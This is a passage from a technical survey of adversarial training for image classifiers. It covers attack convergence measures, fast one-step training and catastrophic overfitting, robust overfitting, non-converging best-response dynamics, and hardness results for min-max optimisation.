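For a two-pixel image with a budget of 0.1, a gradient of $(3,-1)$ and a perturbation of $(0.1, 0.1)$, $c = 0.1\times4 - (0.3-0.1) = 0.2$. The second pixel is at the wrong edge of its allowed range. Moving it to $-0.1$ would raise a linear loss by 0.2 and reduce $c$ to zero.

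Wang and colleagues tested it on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ten-step PGD. They sorted the attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, and the classifier was less accurate on groups with lower values. They also trained classifiers against 20-step PGD with different step sizes. Steps of a half or a quarter of the budget produced the most robust classifiers, and the training attacks for these had FOSC values closest to zero. The losses on the training attacks were almost the same for all step sizes, so comparing losses would not have identified the better classifier. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a sixth of the budget each, changed little. Twelve such steps are already enough to cross the allowed set.

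By this measure, attacks converged better at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100, which made Wang and colleagues suspect that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. They replaced PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final classifier was more robust, and the share of late-training attacks that converged well (FOSC below 0.1) rose from under 30% to over 35%. Early training therefore doesn't need strong attacks, and they may do harm. The experiment doesn't prove that overfitting is the reason, because FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient, and low values early on could also mean that the network's loss was still fairly flat.

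Wang and colleagues turned this into a schedule. In epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC falls below

$$c_t = \max\!\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\Big)$$

The starting value $c_{\max}$ is typical of weak attacks such as FGSM. $T'$ is slightly less than the total number of epochs, so the last epochs use the strongest attacks PGD can produce. In the paper's experiments, this schedule improved robustness over standard PGD training.

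FOSC shows whether an attack has stopped at a stationary point, but not whether that point is the worst case. In the example $uv+2v^2$, the attacker stuck at $v=0.5$ has a FOSC of zero, although the worst case is at the other edge. In the example $\theta\delta^2$, the frozen attack at $\delta=0$ also has a FOSC of zero. FOSC is therefore best combined with random restarts or different attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses FOSC with a threshold of 0.1 as one of several checks before the main evaluation.

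### An attacker that follows a fixed algorithm

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, drop the assumption that the attacker finds the maximum. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does so efficiently in every case, and a real attacker has a limited budget of computation. They treat the attacker as a fixed algorithm $A$ that starts afresh each time, for example ten steps of gradient ascent. Its output $A(\theta)$ depends only on the defender's parameters and perhaps a random seed, so the defender can minimise

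$$g(\theta) = L(\theta, A(\theta))$$

This is an ordinary function of $\theta$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla g(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L + DA(\theta)\,\nabla_\delta L$$

Here $DA(\theta)$ contains the derivatives of the attacker's output with respect to the defender's parameters. PGD training uses only the first part. At an exact maximum inside the allowed set, the second part is zero and the two methods give the same gradient. When the attack stops early, their gradients can point in opposite directions.

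The loss $-\tfrac12u^2+2uv-v^2$ shows this. Suppose the attacker starts at $v=0$ in each round and takes one gradient step of size 0.2, which brings it to $v=0.4u$. The first part of the defender's gradient is $-0.2u$, so a defender that uses only this part moves away from the solution at $u=0$. The second part is $0.48u$, so the full gradient is $0.28u$, and a defender that uses it converges.

Under their smoothness conditions, stochastic gradient descent on $g$ finds a point stationary to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ after a number of gradient computations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many computations. For attackers without randomness, another algorithm needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ or $\varepsilon^{-2}$, depending on how it solves its subproblems. The results also cover an attacker that runs several algorithms and keeps the best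 output. A smoothed version of $g$ decreases almost steadily on average, which rules out endless cycles. Fiez and colleagues estimate that computing the full gradient takes at most about twice as much computation as evaluating $g$.

The guarantee requires both the loss and the attacker's algorithm to be smooth, so that a small change in $\theta$ changes the attack only a little. Fiez and colleagues prove that several steps of gradient ascent, with or without acceleration, meet this condition. The theorem doesn't cover standard PGD, which uses the sign of the gradient, because the sign jumps when the gradient crosses zero. The bound on the number of rounds also grows quickly as the attack gets longer. If each attack step can magnify a difference by 10%, 40 steps can magnify it about 45 times, and the bound grows with the fourth power of that, a factor of roughly four million. This is a worst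 case, but it means the guarantee is strongest for short attacks, which may be far from the maximum.

The other limit is that $g$ approximates the worst-case loss only as well as the attacker maximises the loss. If the attacker in the example takes a step of 0.1 instead of 0.2, then $g(u)=-0.14u^2$. The defender now lowers $g$ without limit by making $u$ larger, while the true worst-case loss, $\tfrac12u^2$, grows. Fiez and colleagues report stable, monotonic improvement in their experiments on GANs and adversarial training, and a clear benefit from differentiating through the attacker. With a weak attacker, though, steady improvement in $g$ is not evidence of robustness, which can only be checked with a stronger attack.

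## Cheap attackers and sudden loss of robustness, 2019 to 2026

Training against a PGD attack of $K$ steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes on clean images and 5,418 minutes against seven PGD steps. For adversarial training on ImageNet, which has over a million larger images, earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs. Researchers therefore looked for attackers that needed less computation. Some worked, but with others the defender lost all its robustness to stronger attacks within about one epoch.

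### Free training

The backward pass that computes the loss gradient for the defender's parameters can also give the gradient for the input, at almost no extra cost. Free adversarial training uses both:

```
δ = 0
for each batch:
    repeat m times:
        g_def, g_att = gradients of L in θ and in x, at x + δ   # one backward pass
        θ = θ - α * g_def
        δ = clip(δ + ε * sign(g_att), -ε, ε)
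```

Repeating each batch $m$ times lets the perturbation build up over several steps. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total computation constant. The last perturbation of one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

These updates are simultaneous and $\delta$ carries over, so the attack again depends partly on earlier values of $\delta$, which is what makes two players circle. With the loss $\theta\delta$ and a defender step size of 0.1, the defender flipped between 0.05 and $-0.05$ against an exact attacker. Under free training from $\theta=0.05$ and $\delta=1$, with $\delta$ limited to between $-1$ and 1, the pair repeats a cycle of eight updates in which $\theta$ swings between $-0.15$ and 0.15. The swing is three times as wide, but it still shrinks with the defender's step size. Earlier values of $\delta$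 affect the attack only briefly because full-size steps take $\delta$ from one end of its range to the other in two updates.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, free training matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
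| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2, free training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in about two days on four GPUs. At a budget of 4, training with two-step PGD reached 36.4%, compared with 31.9% for free training, but took about 3.5 times as long.

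### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that a perturbation made for one batch is a good starting point for the next, and suspected that any non-zero start would do. Their fast adversarial training draws each pixel's change at random from the allowed range, takes one signed gradient step of 1.25 times the maximum change, and clips the result to that range. This method needs two backward passes per batch, but far fewer epochs than free training.

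Fast training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6.3 minutes on one GPU. With the same engineering improvements, mainly a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic, free training and seven-step PGD each took about 17.5 minutes. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on that hardware, with a different network. The faster attack therefore accounts for less than a threefold speed-up, and the rest came from changes that also speed up PGD. PGD also reached a higher accuracy when given more time, with 50.7% after 69 minutes compared with 46.1% for a 12-minute fast run.

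On ImageNet, fast training matched free training's 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, in 12 hours instead of 52. Wong and colleagues also showed that training against a single-step attack can produce real robustness. They trained MNIST networks small enough for exact verification, and at a budget of 0.1 a verifier proved 96.8% of images safe for the fast-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

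But small changes to the recipe could make it fail. When the attack started from the unperturbed image, or took a step of twice the budget, the network kept about 85% accuracy on clean images but had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

### How a run collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18, a standard image network, during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. At first the one-step FGSM attack was nearly as strong as PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

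*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks the collapse batch by batch, with about 380 batches per epoch. First, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular, falls from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robustness then collapses within about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten PGD steps dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The rise makes sense because when the attack no longer raises the loss, the defender is training on effectively clean images.

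Images lose robustness at different times during the collapse. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these early failures tended to be the images the network had classified with the smallest margin. A weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while a ten-step attack defeated the network.

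### How the loss surface misleads one gradient step

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the loss is linear across the allowed set. If the loss curves, a full step can overshoot the peak. Suppose an image has one pixel, the budget is 1, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by

$$c\,\delta(1-\delta), \qquad c>0$$

The slope at $\delta=0$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta=1$, where the change in loss is zero. The worst perturbation is $\delta=0.5$, which raises the loss by $c/4$. The loss under FGSM does not depend on $c$, so training against FGSM does not keep $c$ small. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds the peak in two steps. Real networks show a similar pattern. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations lay inside the allowed range more often against a collapsed network than against a healthy one, where they tended to lie near the edge.

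Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in its allowed set. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network collapsed. They found the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, so tiny changes to the image switched on many ReLU units and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

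It is less clear why training moves towards such a surface. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* offers an explanation based on the shape of the training loss. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Gradient noise could therefore carry the weights in that direction with little resistance. But noise can't be the whole explanation for plain FGSM training. Resetting the weights to their average after every drop in robustness, 68 times in 100 epochs, did not save the run, which the paper attributes to a persistent bias. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a specific trigger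 in its input.

### Shorter steps, aligned gradients and larger noise

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against PGD with every pixel change forced to the edge of the budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety wasn't necessary. They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a budget $\epsilon$ and a step of size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

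$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

With $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=10$ this is about 7.1, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the random start's 45.6%, but only 36.4% with the full step of 8. All three accuracies come from runs with early stopping.

Shorter perturbations only delay the collapse until larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6 to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. The pattern was different on ImageNet, where neither plain FGSM nor the random-start version collapsed at budgets of 2 or 4, and at 6 only the random-start version collapsed, after three epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with many random seeds.

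Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalises the bending directly by adding a multiple of this term to the defender's loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. A linear loss has a penalty of zero. In the one-pixel example, the slope reverses beyond $\delta=0.5$, which covers a quarter of the range from $-1$ to 1, so the penalty is 0.5. FGSM with GradAlign did not collapse at any CIFAR-10 budget up to 16, with five seeds each, or in further tests at 24 and 32. It made training about three times slower than FGSM, because the defender has to differentiate through a gradient.

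Using larger noise takes much less computation. In its survey of earlier remedies, *SORA* (2026) describes N-FGSM, a 2022 method that uses stronger random noise and omits the clipping. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help by shortening the perturbation, because if the noise reaches twice the budget and a full step follows, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 1.5 times the budget. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest another reason noise might help. They simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found they could drop the alignment term and keep only the noise on the images. Training on noisy images may thus keep the loss surface fairly straight without an explicit penalty.

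### One-step methods in 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods, using the same schedule for all of them and the same network on each data set. The table shows some of these methods, plus a later one from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Accuracies are percentages under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder data sets with 100 and 200 classes.

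| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| Free | 44.34 | 21.76 | 13.51 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| NuAT (2021) | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| Weight reset (2026) | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |
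| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the weight-reset method beats even PGD with averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM comes within a quarter of a point of GradAlign in a third of the time. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, does very well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the harder data sets. A good result on CIFAR-10 alone is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other data sets.

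The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is why plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. Selecting checkpoints this way doesn't catch every failure. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 47.2% under 50 PGD steps but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Those figures would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

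The weight-reset method checks validation accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, training resumes from a running average of the weights. In one run, this threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.6%. Raising it to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. However, only one of the latter four needed a reset, and four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. No resets occurred on the other two data sets, so the gains there come from the underlying training method, which also penalises output differences.

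### Robust overfitting

A model trained against a strong multi-step attack can also lose robustness, but gradually and only on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four data sets they tried.

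| Data | Budget | Best robust test accuracy | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The two failures differ in their results on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD breaks the network even on images it trained on. In robust overfitting, the network withstands PGD increasingly well on the training images, but this improvement doesn't carry over to test images. The remedies differ too. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in runs of up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when training went beyond 30 epochs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) nevertheless proposes a common explanation, in which the network forgets features shared by several classes, gradually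 in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. The measurements show that this forgetting accompanies the loss of robustness, but they don't establish that it causes the loss.

The most effective simple remedy was early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Using 1,000 such images and a smaller network, Rice and colleagues obtained 53.1% robust test accuracy, close to the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run. Without early stopping, training ended at 51.2% with masking part of each image, 50.9% with blending pairs of images, and 44.8% with weight decay. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their peak robust accuracy was lower. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

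Early stopping also explained the apparent advantage of TRADES, a well-known refinement of PGD training, over plain PGD training. The published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6%, came from an early checkpoint. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% with the same network, test attack and method of choosing the checkpoint.

### Whether free training generalises better

The generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) argue that free training should have a smaller gap than standard training because it updates the attacker and defender simultaneously. Their analysis uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example changes the expected worst-case loss on any input by at most some amount, the expected gap in loss is also at most that amount.

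Consider two runs whose training sets differ in one image. In standard training, the exact attacker can choose very different perturbations against two almost identical networks, so the runs may separate even on images they share. In free training the perturbation starts from the same random point in both runs and moves by limited steps, so similar networks get similar perturbations. For $T$ updates and $n$ training examples, the upper bounds grow like

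$$\text{standard: } \left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_s+1}}, \qquad \text{free: } \frac{1}{n}\,T^{\frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda_f+1}}$$

If $T=n=50{,}000$ and both constants $\lambda$ equal 1, these come to 1 and about 0.0045, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem makes no convexity assumption, but it does require a smooth loss between 0 and 1 that changes at a bounded rate, a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and a defender step size that shrinks like $c/t$. The norm of the loss gradient with respect to the perturbation must also stay above some positive value $1/\psi$, so that its direction can't change abruptly. This last condition is costly. If $\beta$ measures how fast the gradients can change and each attack step has length $s$, then $\lambda_s=\beta c$ and

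$$\lambda_f = \beta c\left(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+s\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}$$

Cheng and colleagues measured a lower limit of around 0.001 on the gradient norm, which makes $\psi$ about 1,000. With $\beta=c=1$, $s=0.5$ and $m=4$, $\lambda_f$ exceeds 100 million. The free bound at $T=n$ is then very close to 1, and the predicted advantage disappears.

The earlier paper *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, by Xing, Song and Cheng, suggests the opposite. It proves for convex losses that errors in the attack add a term to the stability bound, so a more accurate attack gives a better bound. The two results don't contradict each other, because both compare upper bounds and the true gaps may be much smaller. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own comparison.

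Their experiments do show a smaller gap for free training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks trained with a pixel budget of 8.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Fast | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 |

Most of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on the training images, which falls by 39.5 points while test accuracy rises by 4.5. The theory's bound for fast training is also comparable to its bound for free training, but fast training's measured gap is much closer to PGD's. Early stopping could account for the rest of the advantage. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, PGD training with early stopping reached 53.1% on a similar network at the same budget, about five points more than free training's 48.2%.

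## Cases where best responses never settle, 2019 to 2025

Against an exact attacker, a defender that takes small gradient steps descends the worst-case loss and so cannot cycle. This argument fails if the defender also plays full best responses, retraining each time to minimise its loss on the latest adversarial examples. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this exchange can continue forever with a linear classifier, even though the game has a robust equilibrium.

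### A feature that keeps reversing

In their game the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Each feature $x_i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, and the features are independent of each other once the label is known. The defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

The attacker may move every feature by at most $\epsilon$. Its best response is $\delta=-y\,\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$, the same shift for all points with the same label. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\epsilon$, because the attacker can then push its mean to zero or beyond.

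In one example, the only feature equals $0.5y$, the attacker's budget is 1 and $\lambda=0.1$. If the weight is positive, the attacker changes the feature to $-0.5y$, and the defender's best response is $w=-2$. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, to $1.5y$. The defender responds with $w=2/3$, the attacker returns to $-0.5y$, and the cycle repeats. The classifier gets every clean point right at $w=2/3$ and every clean point wrong at $w=-2$, but in both states the attacker's next move makes it wrong on every point.

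At equilibrium the weight is zero, and the attacker uses only half its budget, shifting the feature by $-0.5y$ so that it is zero for both labels. The feature then carries no information, so the defender gains nothing by using it, and the attacker gains nothing by moving it while the defender ignores it. But whenever the weight is not zero, the attacker's best response is a full-size push, which makes the feature informative again, with the opposite sign to the weight.

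Balcan and colleagues prove the reversal for every non-robust feature: a positive weight in one round becomes zero or negative in the next, and a negative one becomes zero or positive. Between rounds, the weights therefore move by at least the length of their non-robust part:

$$\|w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\|_2^2 \;\ge \sum_{|\mu_i|<\epsilon}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

This alone doesn't rule out convergence, since the non-robust weights could shrink to zero. The second half of the proof uses data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability $p$, and many weak features whose means are positive but below $\epsilon/2$. If there are enough weak features, $\lambda$ is large enough and $p$ is not too close to 1, the share of the squared weight on the weak features is in every round at least

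$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{(1-\epsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\epsilon)^2}$$

For 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, this comes to about 35%. The total weight also stays above a positive constant, so the sequence never converges.

This game nevertheless always has an equilibrium. All equilibria have the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The defender can find this classifier by minimising the worst-case loss, which has a closed form for linear classifiers and is convex. Balcan and colleagues call this method optimal adversarial training.

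### What the cycle needs

On synthetic data with 2,000 features, $p=0.7$ and the means and budget just given, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both, the most the robust feature allows. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per feature, the sum of the weak features is about $20y$, give or take 0.45, so it predicts the label perfectly on clean data. The attack changes the sum to about $-20y$, which reverses the predictions.

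They also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s on MNIST, with the defender taking five gradient steps per round. At a perturbation budget of 64/255, robust accuracy in round 10 was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the closed-form method. At 96/255 the figures were 0% and about 50%, and at 128/255 both methods failed.

With one defender gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, alternating training lost about 10 points of robust accuracy, and with three, almost 20 in total. The small example is consistent with this, since a defender that takes single steps of size 0.1 from $w=2/3$ moves down to zero and then jitters within about 0.15 of it. Standard PGD training takes one defender step per attack, so the theorem is not evidence that it cycles. The theorem applies more directly to long retraining on a fixed batch of attacks, as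 in Hamm and Mehra's 80 rounds on MNIST, where the second retraining undid most of the first.

The cycle also requires a defender that trains only on the latest attack. Mixing in clean data can stop the cycle without making the defender robust. In the small example, the weight keeps reversing if less than half of the data is clean, but if more than half is clean, a positive weight stays positive and the cycle stops. With three-quarters clean data, training looks stable because the defender has stopped responding to the attack, and the weight settles at 2, where clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is zero.

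Training on all past attacks works better than training on only the latest one. Suppose the defender trains equally on all the attacked versions so far, as in fictitious play, while the attacker still responds only to the current classifier. The stored versions average out to a feature with mean zero, which is what the equilibrium attack produces. The defender's weight on that feature shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ and is within 0.15 of zero after 100 rounds.

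### Equilibria that need randomness

The equilibrium in this game depends on the attacker facing no penalty for pointless perturbations. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) penalised the attacker slightly, either for each point it moves or for how far it moves them. They proved that no equilibrium then exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack.

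With a penalty on the number of points moved, the attacker leaves alone every point that it cannot push across the decision boundary. It moves the positive examples that lie just inside the boundary to the other side. The strip they came from now contains only negative examples, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip as negative. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Without a penalty, the attacker may shift every point towards the boundary. For two bell curves on a line, the best boundary then stays where it was, giving a trivial equilibrium.

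Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. The defender draws one classifier from the mixture at random for each input. On CIFAR-10 their mixture kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Both figures are only as reliable as the attack, and Pinot and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had defeated earlier defences that combined classifiers by voting.

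In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the attacker and the defender randomise. In their example, half the data has label $-1$ and is at 0. The other half has label $+1$ and is split equally between the points $-1$ and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has two rules. The first predicts $+1$ only to the left of $-0.5$, and the second predicts $+1$ only to the right of 0.5.

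Under attack, either rule alone misclassifies every point. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess where to send the points at 0, and the error falls to 75%. If the attacker always sends them to 1, the defender can switch to the first rule and reduce the error to 50%. The attacker then switches to $-1$, and so on. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose between 1 and $-1$, neither side gains by changing. The example depends on the restriction to two rules, since a classifier that always answers $-1$ would be wrong only half the time.

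The general theorem has no such restriction. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the error rate of a network with continuous activations, the duality gap is zero when both sides randomise. At least an approximate equilibrium therefore exists. The attacker always has an optimal mixture, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one. Meunier and colleagues also give algorithms for finite mixtures, but the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training will find a good one.

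### Cycles that contain no solution

Small gradient steps on both sides can also end in a permanent cycle, even with the update rules that cure circling on the product game. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a slight curvature to that game:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\Big(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\Big)$$

In continuous time, the squared radius $r^2$ of the orbit changes, averaged over one lap, at the rate

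$$\varepsilon\Big(r^2-\tfrac34r^4\Big)$$

This is positive inside the circle $r^2=4/3$ and negative outside it, so pairs starting on either side approach a cycle of radius about 1.15, on which the defender and attacker both keep moving forever.

Extragradient, optimistic and alternating updates differ from plain steps by a correction proportional to the step size, so as the steps shrink, all these methods follow the same continuous flow. On the pure product game this flow moves neither inward nor outward, so even a tiny correction determines the outcome, but with some curvature the flow itself determines it. Hsieh and colleagues proved that with suitably shrinking steps, all these methods, including variants with several steps per side, are drawn to the same attracting cycles with high probability if they start nearby. A fixed step well above $\varepsilon$ lets extragradient spiral into the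 origin, but the origin is not a solution, because the attacker could raise the loss by moving to $y=\pm1$.

In the second example from Hsieh and colleagues, a stable solution near $(0.08, 0.4)$ is surrounded by an unstable cycle that repels pairs approaching from outside. Averaging the parameters made the run settle at a point that is not a solution. Adam failed on both examples, and some adaptive methods tended towards solutions of the reversed problem, in which the maximisation comes first. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large GANs. Their analysis also excludes methods that compute best responses, so it applies more to trained attackers than to PGD training.

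### How hard a local solution is to find

Results from complexity theory make it unlikely that any efficient update rule can avoid such failures on all smooth losses. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that even deciding whether a saddle point exists is NP-hard. The loss $(x-y)^2$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, has none, because the defender minimises it by matching the attacker, who can then raise it by moving away.

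At an approximate local solution, neither side can improve by more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. Such solutions always exist if $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. Finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but the known proof that one exists may involve following an exponentially long path. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest of them, which include computing Nash equilibria of general two-player games.

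A second theorem relies on no unproved assumption. If an algorithm can only query the loss and its gradient, the number of queries it needs is exponential in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, $L$, the number of parameters and the steepness of the loss. For minimisation, the number is at most proportional to $L/\varepsilon$. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, attribute the difference to min-max optimisation's lack of a potential function, a quantity that improves with every step. Gradient descent has one, the loss itself, so it cannot return to where it started.

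The proofs of 2020 relied on coupled constraints, under which the choices open to one side depend on what the other has chosen. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that with such constraints even bilinear losses can be hard. But in adversarial training the perturbation budget does not depend on the classifier's parameters, so these results did not apply directly. Later work closed most of this gap:

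| Work | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* | Symmetric games, quadratic losses | Finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni | Independent constraints | Finding a local solution is PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* | Independent constraints | Exponentially many queries, with no unproved assumption |
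| Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* | One number per player | At least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries for deterministic algorithms |

The last bound implies that making the error tolerance $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller can require 100 times as many queries, even with only two variables in total. For convex-concave losses, by contrast, the number of queries need only grow as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

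These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works on every smooth game, but they don't show that training a particular network is hard. In practice, the adversarial loss in PGD training usually falls steadily. Practitioners can also avoid the lower bounds by changing the problem. Fiez and colleagues do this by fixing the attacker's algorithm in advance, which leaves the defender with a function to minimise.

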